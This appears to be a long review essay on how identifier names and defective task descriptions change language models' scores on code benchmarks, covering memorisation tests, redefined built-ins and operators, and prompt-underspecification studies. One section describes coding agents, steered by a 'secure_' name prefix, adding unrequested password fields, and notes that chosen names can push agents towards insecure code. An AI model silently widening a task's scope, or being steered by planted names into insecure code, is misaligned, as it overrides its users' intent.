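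LiveCodeBench summaries changed much less, and Llama 4's improved slightly. Names in contest solutions carry little information to begin with. Their median length is about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval, and the algorithm usually shows what the program is for. For example, one solution turns a string into a palindrome by replacing both characters in each mirrored pair with the smaller of the two, and the models summarised it correctly whatever its variables were called.

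None of this requires recall, because a model can read the purpose of the class from the name `MinesweeperGame`, and that purpose is what a summary should contain. GPT-4o is also an odd choice of judge because it was one of the four models tested, although the scores of its own summaries fell the most.

### Predicting what a program returns

The second task, output prediction, is a clearer test because renaming removes nothing the model needs. A model that executes the code step by step should score the same under any names, provided it can tell them apart.

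Le and colleagues kept only the more complicated programs, measured by the number of separate paths through the code. That left 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. The prompt told the model to simulate the program step by step. These are the Pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Benchmark and model | Original | Anonymous | Ambiguous | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
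| ClassEval: Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval: Llama 4 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

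Of the 32 scores for renamed code, 31 are lower than the score for the original code. The exception is Llama 4 on ClassEval, which scored 2.3 points higher with anonymous names. Several other scores barely changed. DeepSeek V3 lost 0.2 points on ClassEval with cross-domain names and 0.7 on LiveCodeBench with anonymous ones, and GPT-4o lost 0.6 on LiveCodeBench with misleading names. When a model had three attempts per program, a few more scores equalled or exceeded the original.

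Although 31 of 32 scores fell, the drops are not independent evidence, because the four schemes share one baseline. If a model did unusually well on the original programs by luck, its scores would drop under all four schemes. But the larger drops are too big to explain this way, and they are surprising in a task where the names shouldn't matter.

Ambiguous names lowered scores the most on average, by about 9 points on ClassEval and 14 on LiveCodeBench. Misleading names lowered LiveCodeBench scores the least, by only about 3 points. This is surprising because false names were clearly the most harmful kind in Face/Off and in the output predictions of the two small reasoning models.

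### Old answers to new inputs

Le and colleagues suspected that models sometimes recalled the published output instead of calculating it. To check, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed each program's correct output. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as True and False, because a wrong guess could easily match the published output. Then they counted how often a model gave the published output for the new input.

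Suppose a benchmark's published test for `count_overdue` has the answer 2, and a researcher changes the dates so that the correct answer is 7. A model that miscounts might output 6 or 8, but if it outputs 2, it may well have memorized the published test.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 with ambiguous names and 2 with misleading ones. Llama 4 gave it 9, 5 and 3 times, and DeepSeek V3 never did. The effect nearly disappeared on ClassEval, where GPT-4o gave the old output once and DeepSeek V3 twice, all with the original names, and Llama 4 never did.

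Lost information can't explain this result, because it wouldn't lead a model to produce the published output of a different test. Le and colleagues conclude that identifiers cue models to recall memorised pairs of code and output. GPT-4o's drop from 13 to 2 is hard to attribute to chance. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, even if the two old answers under misleading names came from programs outside the original 13. Llama 4's drop from 9 to 3 is weaker evidence, because chance would produce it between 3% and 15% of the time, depending on how much the two sets of programs overlap.

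A model can also produce the old output without remembering it. If a new input differs from the old one in a single item and the model overlooks that item, it will calculate the old answer. Le and colleagues consider such accidental matches negligible, but they didn't run the same test on new programs, which have no published answers to remember. That control would show how many matches come from ordinary mistakes.

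### Recall and the lost points

The changes in old answers and in accuracy don't match well enough to support Le and colleagues' further claim that memory inflates benchmark scores and renaming brings them down. For GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, misleading names removed nearly all the old answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Ambiguous names left more of the old answers in place and lowered accuracy by 14.2 points. Llama 4 shows the same mismatch, losing 4.7 points under misleading names and 23.8 under ambiguous ones. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer, yet it lost 7.5 points under ambiguous names.

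The recall may still have been real. A model might remember an answer and also be able to work it out, so blocking its memory would not lower its score. But something else must explain most of the lost points. With ambiguous names, an obvious candidate is that long strings of similar characters are hard to copy and easy to confuse, so a model may lose track of which variable is which, as people would. Ambiguous names produced the largest drops, but this confusion makes them the worst scheme for studying memory. Anonymous names would have been a better test, but the reported counts of old answers cover only the ambiguous and misleading schemes.

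The results also call for caution. The ClassEval sample has only 37 programs, so many of the differences amount to one or two programs. The LiveCodeBench sample has 96, so each program should be worth about one point, but the published percentages don't fit that sample. They all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 147, and some, such as 75.5, can't result from running 96 programs five times.

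The study's text also doesn't match its tables in places. The text describes double-digit drops for nearly all models on LiveCodeBench, with several above 20–30%, but only 6 of the 16 drops in the table reach 10 points and only one exceeds 20. It also gives Llama 4's score for renamed LiveCodeBench summaries as 80.2 instead of 78.2. The introduction stresses that renaming hurts output prediction, while the conclusion describes the same performance as "largely invariant", and the tables support something between the two.

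Le and colleagues released the renamed programs as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf, which they recommend as a fairer measure of whether models can follow code. They report that most of the drops from original to renamed code are between 3 and 7%. A model could do about as well on both versions because it never relied on memory or because it recognised the program despite the new names, so these small drops don't show that the benchmark suppresses memorisation, as Le and colleagues claim it does. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether a model's score holds when the names change.

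Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested seven models on 20 functions from a public benchmark, and three of the models scored highest on the anonymous version. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 15.6% to 23.4%. This would be unexpected if the models were simply recalling code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that unfamiliar names may discourage superficial pattern matching. That is a reasonable guess, but Llama 3.1 8B still failed about three-quarters of the time on the anonymous version, so its results are poor evidence for any explanation.

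### Other evidence of recall

Other experiments show more directly that models remember code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on particular functions with closely related models that had seen those functions less or not at all. Each model received a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then wrote the rest. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions, the model with more exposure wrote code that looked different from the original but behaved like it in at least 80% of tests, while the model with less or no exposure did not. A text comparison would miss this memorisation, because models can store a function's logic as well as its wording. However, the prompt contained much more than a name, and Meeus and colleagues didn't vary the name by itself.

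Names can also serve as cues when the model itself writes them. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, gave models problems that call for a particular classic algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They then blocked the models from producing the tokens of the algorithm's name, but changed nothing else about the models. Success fell by 19–39%. The models seem to use the name as a step towards the method, although blocking a word that a model would otherwise write may itself disrupt its answer.

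Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, ran a code-writing version of the changed-input test. They kept a function's signature, changed one piece of the required logic and rewrote the description to match. Some models still produced something close to the old solution. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models did this less on easy problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model didn't do it at all, but the pattern persisted on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove a model was trained on the original problem. A correct new solution would also look much like the old one, since only one piece of the logic changed.

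The remaining prediction is that renaming should hurt performance more on familiar code. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tests this on real bugs from two Java datasets: Defects4J, which is old and widely copied, and GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023. The researchers replaced names with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. On the old bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 77.3% to 72.4% and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 61.9%. Neither model got worse on the newer bugs. GPT-4o-mini lost 8.7 points there, but on only 15 bugs.

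For four open models, De Koning and colleagues could also measure how predictable the original file was to each model, which is a rough sign of whether the model had been trained on it. The drops were largest for the most predictable code. This only partly supports the recall hypothesis, because three of the four models also had larger drops on the least predictable code. The comparison covers only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten tries, so lucky fixes in the first round probably account for part of the drop. Renaming rarely made a significant difference by itself. It mostly did harm when combined with structural changes, so the models probably remembered more than the names.

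### A test with known training data

Meeus and colleagues chose models with public training data, but most of the other studies tested models whose exact training data outsiders don't know. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *ALIAS*, addressed this problem by doing some of the training themselves. Their tasks were in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave, so that a program called a model checker can search for design errors. The language model reads an English description and writes the TLA+ specification. The researchers renamed the original author's identifiers to random strings in both the description and the file used to check the answer.

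Bisharat and colleagues first tested two existing models. After renaming, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28.3% correct to 18.2%, and GPT-5 from 9.2% to 7.0%. Most of Opus 4.8's drop came from the grading, so it is not strong evidence of memorisation. The checker looked up properties by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description left out at least one required name. A model could guess an original name such as `TypeOK`, which is a common convention in TLA+, but not its replacement, `Octvcq`. The researchers then graded the same answers by behaviour, ignoring names, on the 90 tasks where this was possible. Opus 4.8 went from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and GPT-5 scored 10.9% both times.

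The controlled test used two copies of the same model, each given further training on a different half of the tasks, so every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. The test was done with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and repeated with Gemma 4 31B.

Training did leave a memory of the reference solutions, since each model assigned them a higher probability afterward. Changing the names in the solutions removed about half of that increase. Part of the drop was on keywords and symbols that the renaming hadn't changed, as one would expect if the old names had helped the model recall the rest of the code.

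The effect on correct answers was much less clear. Renaming lowered the Qwen copies' accuracy by 3.3 points more on familiar tasks than on new ones, and the Gemma copies' accuracy by 3.6 points more, but both uncertainty ranges include zero. On tasks that a copy had never trained on, renaming still lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.9 points. Memory of the task can't explain that drop, so it probably reflects the difficulty of working with random names. Gemma's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on these tasks, which could be chance.

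Each copy saw its tasks only three times, during light training that adjusted a small part of the model. A famous benchmark problem may appear far more often in ordinary training data, so recall could matter more in commercial models than it did here. But the Qwen result means that a drop after renaming isn't enough to show recall. Shen and colleagues are similarly cautious about Face/Off. They call learned associations between words and code a plausible contributor to the errors, but say that their results don't directly identify a mechanism inside the model.

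## When the usual meaning of a name outweighs its definition

A program can give a familiar name an unfamiliar meaning. Suppose a file contains this function:

```python
def first(items):
    return items[-1]
```

Suppose a Python function named `first` returns `items[-1]`, the last item in a list. A model that calls `first(queue)` to get the front of the queue has followed the usual meaning of the name, even though the definition is in its context. A model that takes `items[-1]` for the second-last item has instead misread the code, and would probably do the same if the function were named `func0`. Following the usual meaning leads to one particular wrong answer, the one that would be right if the name were accurate, while misreadings can lead to many different ones.

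Face/Off's misleading names create a similar conflict, but the model has to work out from the rest of the code that a name is misleading. Other experiments state the new meaning outright, so missing information is a less likely explanation for the model's errors.

### Two built-in functions exchange names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used Python's built-in functions, which every program can call without defining them. Python lets a program reassign their names. One prompt begins like this:

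```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Normally `len` returns the length of a value and `print` displays a value. The first line exchanges the two names, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. For the list 3, 8, 12, the inner call returns the length, 3, and the outer call displays it. The familiar `print(len(x))` now stops the program with an error, because the inner call displays the list and returns `None`, Python's empty value, which has no length for the outer call to return.

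The researchers built 1,000 such prompts from functions in 559 GitHub repositories. Each function had a description and used at least two built-in functions. For each prompt, they exchanged two of these built-in functions at random. The original body was then the wrong answer, and the same body with the two names swapped was the right one. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two bodies, and counted the model as correct if it gave the right one a higher probability.

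All the models tested scored zero. They were several sizes of GPT-3, InstructGPT, OPT and FLAN-T5, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, and of CodeGen and Codex, which had extra training on code.

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the claim about size in the paper's title rests on a second measure, a loss that rises as a model becomes more confident in the wrong body. This loss rose with model size in the OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, a pattern known as inverse scaling, with a correlation of at least 0.94 on logarithmic scales. CodeGen's loss was mostly flat, and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. The larger Codex model did better than the smaller one, but two models are too few for a trend. So the finding that larger models fail harder applies to general text models of that period. Extra training on code seems to have stopped larger models from doing worse, but the code-trained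 models still never preferred the correct body.

The researchers could not see the probabilities of the chat models of early 2023, so they showed the models both programs and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also failed to produce the right continuation when given hints over several rounds of conversation.

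Memorisation may explain part of the trend with model size. The wrong answer was always the original code, which came from public repositories with at least 100 stars, and some of the models may have trained on it. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that memorisation increases with model size. A larger model might therefore prefer the original body partly because it has memorised it, and only partly because it relies on the usual meaning of `len`. Testing newly written functions would separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include any.

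### Later tests with redefined symbols

The 2023 trend may not hold for larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already reported that performance on other inverse-scaling tasks recovered in some cases when models were trained with up to five times more computation. According to the survey, the paper suggests that these tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which a large enough model can learn to ignore. In the identifier swap, the distractor task would be to write the function as if the first line were not there.

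Later experiments changed the rules of a language in other ways. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used ThonPy, a fictional language identical to Python except that it numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the later test closest to the identifier swap. The researchers gave models a program and a complete set of formal rules for a small language similar to C, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version of the rules, familiar operators swapped meanings, such as `+` with `-` and `<` with `>`, so `7 + 2` was 5. In another, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords.

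The new symbols work like anonymous names, because they have no usual meaning to get in the way. The exchanged operators work like misleading ones. These are the results for 162 short programs, in percent:

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
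| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The last column shows that the first three models could apply unfamiliar rules reasonably well, but they almost never did so when the symbols already had another meaning. A model that ignored the new rules would get nearly every program wrong, so scores of 2% suggest that a model was ignoring them. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 25% to 77% under the usual meanings, but by itself it did not help under the exchanged meanings, where Llama scored 5% without it and 2% with it.

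Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored almost as well under exchanged meanings as under the usual ones, which is the best evidence that this failure is not inherent to language models. However, when the researchers wrote the same rules in a second formal notation, QwQ's score under exchanged meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%, so whether a model follows a definition can evidently depend heavily on how it is written. Gemini also did worse on machine-generated programs of about 800 lines, where its score fell from 69% under the usual meanings to 39% or 26% under exchanged meanings, depending on the notation. With new symbols, it fell to 47% or 49%, so much of that loss came from unfamiliarity alone.

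In a follow-up with an easier task, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*) asked open models of up to 32 billion parameters whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. Each valid program had five broken versions: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder by zero, and an undeclared variable. On short programs, exchanged meanings lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and new symbols lowered it by 32, whereas in the earlier study exchanged meanings had caused the larger drop.

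This does not show that the usual meanings did less harm here, because the exchange disguises only one of the five errors. A division by zero appears as `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless to a model that ignores the new rules, while the other four errors look the same as before. Such a model could still be right in five cases out of six, or 83%. No model scored above 81% under exchanged meanings, so these scores are not evidence that any model followed the exchange. Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell. The new symbols did more harm partly because they also replaced `break` and `continue`, and the models had particular trouble with errors involving those keywords.

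Both studies test reading rather than writing. The identifier swap tests which code a model predicts will come next, and a model that can calculate with exchanged operators might still write the usual `print(len(x))`. I expect the strongest models of late 2026 to get the three-line example right, but these studies don't show that.

### Correct logic under wrong names

Claude Opus 4.6 kept false names when it restored obfuscated code, even after explicit warnings. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four versions of the request, three times each. The strongest warned that the table of names might be adversarial and told the model to check each one. In all 12 runs, the model kept `attraction` for the repulsive force and `amplification` for the factor that slows the points down. It took longer when asked to check the names, about 53 seconds compared with 37.

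Changing the task had more effect than adding warnings. The table shows how many of five runs kept each false name:

| Request | `attraction` | `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the readable code | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 |

Guzmán Lorenzo then compared the restored programs with the fresh ones. Both had the same numerical settings and the same four formulas, including one for a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. The check covered only these parts, but it suggests that the model corrected the names without changing the calculation.

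The usual meaning of the false names does not explain their survival well. Guzmán Lorenzo first suspected that names survived because they were plausible in a physics program, but `combustion`, which has nothing to do with repulsion, also survived in all five runs, as did `invoice` for an estimate of distance in the pathfinding program. The model may have treated the table of names as source text to preserve. When all the names came from engineering, however, it corrected them in all five runs. Guzmán Lorenzo conjectures that the model recognised the whole vocabulary as belonging to another field, but names from finance gave mixed results.

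This failure is almost the reverse of the identifier swap, where the familiar name led the models to prefer a program that doesn't work. Here the program works, but the name is misleading to the next reader. In a small follow-up on readable code, a fresh copy of Opus 4.6 had to check the restored names. It noticed wrong names in two of three runs but did not fully correct them in any run.

### A prefix that changes the project

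A name can also influence code written later. In June 2026, Jonathan Eicher and Rafael Irgolič of Antimemetic AI, a small research organisation, reported an experiment in which coding agents built a document management program and then extended it twice. The four initial function names began with `secure_`, `safe_`, `energetic_`, `lazy_` or `unsafe_`, or belonged to a control group. Each of these six conditions had three runs of three tasks, so the 54 tasks came from only 18 separate projects.

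The task never mentioned authentication, but in all three `secure_` projects the agents added password fields and hashed the passwords with bcrypt, a standard method of storing them in a form that is hard to reverse. They did not add password hashing to any of the other 15 projects. The other prefixes seem to have had effects too. With `safe_`, agents invented their own hierarchy of error types, and with `energetic_` they wrote background workers.

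Every task went to a new agent that knew the project only through its code, so it could pick up a prefix only from the files. An agent that saw `secure_create_user` would name its own function `secure_upload_document`, and the next agent then found more prefixed names than the first had. Training on real code would encourage this, since names within a project tend to resemble one another. Agents mostly did not use the prefixes in a new, structurally distinct part of the program. The only exception was `energetic_`, which appeared there in two of three projects.

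Eicher and Irgolič had noticed earlier that the vocabulary of agent-written projects settles quickly. In one such project, the vocabulary's similarity to its final version rose from 8% to 81% in a single set of changes, whereas human-written projects approached their final vocabulary more gradually. The researchers acknowledge that the projects also differed in other ways, such as duration and number of contributors.

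Three runs are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the password hashing. If three of the 18 projects had gained it for reasons unrelated to the prefix, the probability that they would be exactly the three `secure_` projects is 1 in 816. That calculation is fair only for a difference that someone would have looked for in advance, because a researcher who compares 18 programs in dozens of ways will find some feature that happens to appear in only one group. But added security is an obvious difference to look for in the `secure_` projects.

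Three runs give much less information about how often the effect occurs. If the prefix led to password hashing in only 37% of projects, hashing would appear in all three runs about 5% of the time. The result for `energetic_` is even weaker evidence. If each of the five prefixes had a 20% chance of crossing into a new part of each project, at least one prefix would do so in two or more of its three projects about 42% of the time.

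Password hashing is also only one sign of security, and adding passwords creates something new to protect. Eicher and Irgolič have an interest in a positive result because they want to use names and comments to steer agents, as they explain in their Manifund funding request, *emergent misalignment and memetic replication in multi agent codebases*. Deliberately chosen names can also push models and agents towards insecure code.

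### Names as evidence of what the author wants

Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell (2024), in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, call identifier names "a primary semantic signal in code". A name records what somebody meant the code to do, and that person may have made a mistake in the code itself. Take this function:

```python
def highest_price(prices):
    return min(prices)
```

For the prices 3, 8 and 12, the function returns 3, and a model that predicts 12 is wrong. If the model is asked to find a bug, though, the name is good evidence that the author wanted `max`. A request to display the highest price on a web page is harder. Calling the function would display 3, and correcting it might break other code that depends on the lowest price. The model should look for such code and tell the user about the conflict.

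The identifier swap leaves less doubt. The line `len, print = print, len` is clearly deliberate, and a function that follows it must use the new meanings to run. A programmer might well suspect a prank and say so, but would still have to write `len(print(x))` or remove the line. The same applies to operators that the prompt explicitly redefines. Renamed library functions are similar, except that a coding agent may have to search the repository for their definitions.

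The right choice of name in restored code depends on whether the user wants the original names or plans to maintain the program. Opus 4.6 used the old name in the code and recorded the correct one in a comment. It could have served both purposes by swapping the two.

The `secure_` prefix contradicts nothing, so following it is easier to defend. Someone who names a function `secure_create_user` presumably cares about security, and checking inputs carefully would be a modest response. Adding password fields is a bigger guess, because it changes what data the program stores and what its users have to supply, and the author may already have had another login system in mind. An agent that adds them should at least tell the author that it was guessing.

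Names become weaker evidence of what a person wants once agents write some of them. In the prefix experiment, a person chose the first four names, but an agent chose `secure_upload_document`. The next agent cannot tell from the code which names reflect a person's wishes and which are an earlier agent's guesses.

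## Vague and incomplete task descriptions

A programmer who distrusts a name can check it against the task description, but the description may have defects too. If a defective description still allows only one correct behavior, a failed test shows that the model made a mistake, but if it allows several, the model may have chosen a correct one that the test rejects.

### Four kinds of defect

Suppose the full description of `count_overdue` is "Count the loans whose due date is earlier than today." It could go wrong in these ways:

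| Defect | Defective description | Correct programs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | "Coutn the laons whose deu date is earlier than today." | One |
| Vague wording | "Work out how many loans have a date that has gone by." | One, with some interpretation |
| Missing requirement | "Count the overdue loans." | Two, differing on loans due today |
| Contradiction | "Count the loans whose due date is earlier than today. For a single loan due today, return 1." | None that fits both sentences |

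Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalize this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. A description d has a set of feasible interpretations, I(d), which are programs that each behave differently. The description is under-specified if the set has more than one member, and the intended program is one of them. Strictly, a contradictory description has no feasible interpretations. In practice, a programmer has to drop one of the conflicting statements, so Richter and Papadakis treat each way of resolving the conflict as an interpretation.

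The boundary between vague wording and a missing requirement is not sharp. Replacing "sort" with "arrange" does no harm in "sort the names in ascending order", but "arrange the names" could mean several things. "Count the overdue loans" leaves unclear whether a loan due today is overdue, but a worked example elsewhere in the specification, in which such a loan gives 0, would supply the missing requirement.

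### Early tests with small edits

At first, researchers mostly tested small surface edits, which are easy to generate and should not change the correct answer. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied about 30 kinds of these edits to HumanEval and MBPP. Edits to descriptions included typos ("Wrihe a function"), random capitals, synonyms, and translation into German and back. Edits to function names turned `find_char_long` into `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long`.

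ReCode made ten kinds of edit to the task descriptions, with five random variants of each. Its main score is a worst case, which counts a task as solved only if the model passed all of these variants. CodeGen-16B, the strongest model tested, solved 30.5% of HumanEval with the original prompts and 12.8% by this standard. With edited function names it solved 21.3%. These losses are not comparable with the loss after a single edit, because a model with many borderline tasks would do badly under this rule even if each edit fixed as many programs as it broke.

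ReCode also counts the tasks whose outcome changes in either direction, because a program that becomes correct after an edit that should not affect meaning is arguably a sign of instability too. When the descriptions were edited, CodeGen-16B's outcome changed on 35% of HumanEval tasks. A few of the edits did change the meaning, however. For example, the synonym tool turned "words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" into "words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

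A single typo in a prompt can make a weak model write an incorrect program. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (Rabbi, Ding and Yang, 2025) extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript. In its example, a small CodeGen model wrote a correct function called `greatestCommonDivisor`. When the name became `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model wrote a loop that always returns the function's second argument unchanged. For 25 and 15 it returns 15, although the prompt gives the answer as 5.

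### Ten models and three kinds of change

HumanEval and MBPP describe each task in a few lines, so any vagueness or omission could matter a great deal. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compares HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, where each problem has a full prose statement, a list of constraints, the input and output formats, and several sample cases.

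The researchers used all of HumanEval and 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks. They had GPT-5-mini write three altered versions of each description, one with a requirement removed, one with vaguer wording, and one with surface errors such as typos. For example, one HumanEval task asks for a function `intersperse` that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. The version with a requirement removed says only to insert the number "into the input list", without saying where. The vaguer version calls the function `place_between` and asks it to put a value "between neighboring entries". The version with surface errors misspells a parameter and damages some punctuation.

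A second model checked the removals and judged that 11% of those on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench had not taken out exactly one requirement. It also judged 39% of the LiveCodeBench removals unnatural, so those prompts may not resemble what people write.

Eight of the ten models were open and had 6.7 to 34 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Each model wrote one program per prompt at temperature zero. The table shows the average change in Pass@1, in percentage points.

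| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Surface noise | −1.0 | −0.4 |

(For surface noise on HumanEval, the paper's text gives a loss of 1.5 points, but its scores for the ten models average 1.0.)

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench problem repeats much of its information across prose, constraints and samples, so a model can recover from one place what an edit removed from another. In one of their examples, the task asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The edit deleted "distinct positive". Taken literally, the new task has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as one likes. But the samples still give 18 for n = 5 and k = 4, and a careful reader can work out both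 missing words from that number. It is the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6, whereas five copies of 1 would give 5, and distinct integers including zero would give 14.

Akli and colleagues also measured the models' attention, meaning how heavily the last processing step weighted each part of the prompt. On LiveCodeBench, 30–50% of attention went to the format description and samples, which edits usually leave intact. This fits their account but supports it only weakly, since attention to a passage doesn't show that the model used its content.

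MBPP's task descriptions are even shorter than HumanEval's. The companion paper, *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), reports results for the same changes on MBPP. Removing a requirement lowered scores by an average of 7.9 points, and vaguer wording lowered them by 2.4. Relative to the original scores, removing a requirement had about the same effect on MBPP as on HumanEval (17% and 16%), but vaguer wording had only about half the effect. Redundancy alone would not predict that smaller effect. A likely reason is that the MBPP prompts shown in the paper are single sentences with no function name to change.

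Many constraints may also be unnecessary rather than redundant. If a prompt limits road lengths to 10⁹, a programmer knows how large the numbers may get, which can matter for speed, but the limit doesn't change which answer is correct. Removing the limit leaves the task fully determined even if nothing else in the prompt repeats it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to delete requirements that do affect the answer, once with the samples that imply them and once without.

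### What the averages hide

GPT-5-mini scored 52.5% on LiveCodeBench both with the original descriptions and with the vaguer ones. But 62 tasks went from pass to fail and 62 others from fail to pass, so the outcome changed on 124 tasks. These are the averages per model:

| Benchmark and change | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Share of passing programs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, requirement removed | 4.7 | 24.0 | 20% |
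| HumanEval, vaguer wording | 7.9 | 19.5 | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench, requirement removed | 29.4 | 38.7 | 15% |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer wording | 41.1 | 43.0 | 17% |
| LiveCodeBench, surface noise | 29.6 | 33.8 | 13% |

The last row is calculated by subtracting the other two LiveCodeBench rows from the totals in Akli and colleagues' table on test coverage, since they don't report it directly. The net loss matches the scores for surface noise.

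The detailed prompts of LiveCodeBench did not make individual results stable. As the last column shows, a program that passed with the original description was about as likely to fail after vaguer wording on LiveCodeBench as on HumanEval. The net effect on LiveCodeBench is close to zero because the models initially failed about 800 of its tasks, and a small fraction of those turned into passes, which roughly offset the new failures. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 initially failed only seven tasks, so it could gain at most seven.

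Comparing deleted requirements with typos tests redundancy better than the net scores do, because typos remove no requirement. On LiveCodeBench, deleting a requirement broke only about five more programs per model than typos did. On HumanEval, the net loss from deleting a requirement was more than ten times the loss from typos. So a missing requirement seems to have mattered a great deal on HumanEval and little on LiveCodeBench, as Akli and colleagues say. But almost any edit would also cause many changes.

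The same way of counting weakens their claim that stronger models were no more robust. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each lost 9.7 percentage points on HumanEval when a requirement was removed, close to the average. But they started with far more passing programs, so they lost only 12% and 11% of them, while the eight open models lost between 17% and 33%.

### Paraphrased text and renamed functions

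The vaguer HumanEval prompts changed both the text and the function's name. To separate the two effects, Akli and colleagues also tested a version with the vaguer text and the original function name. The table shows the change in points from each step.

| Model | Paraphrased text | Renamed function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −3.1 | −9.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | −2.4 | −5.5 |
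| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Codestral-22B | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| StarCoder2-15B | −11.0 | −0.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | −9.7 | +3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −5.4 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.6 | −7.3 |

The paper lists changes of −3.7 and +1.2 for DeepSeek-Coder-33B. The model scored 72.0 with the original prompt, 73.2 with the paraphrased text, and 68.3 with both the paraphrased text and the new name, so −3.7 is the total change over the two steps.

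On average, changing the text lowered scores by 3.9 points and changing the name lowered them by 3.2. Akli and colleagues say that the name matters most in smaller models, and take this as a sign that these models use it to recall memorized code. The pattern is hard to see with the corrected row, because changing the name lowered scores more than changing the text did in two of the three small models, but also in DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Claude Sonnet 4.

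One HumanEval task accounts for 0.6 points, so many of these differences come from only a few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's loss from renaming is unlikely to be due to chance, because it had failed only six tasks before the renaming and failed a net 12 more after it.

The tests could have caused some of the losses. If a prompt asks for `place_between` but the test still calls `intersperse`, a correct program stops with an error. Akli and colleagues write that they left the tests unchanged, but don't say whether the tests used the new names. The models still passed most of the renamed tasks, so the tests can't have failed on every new name.

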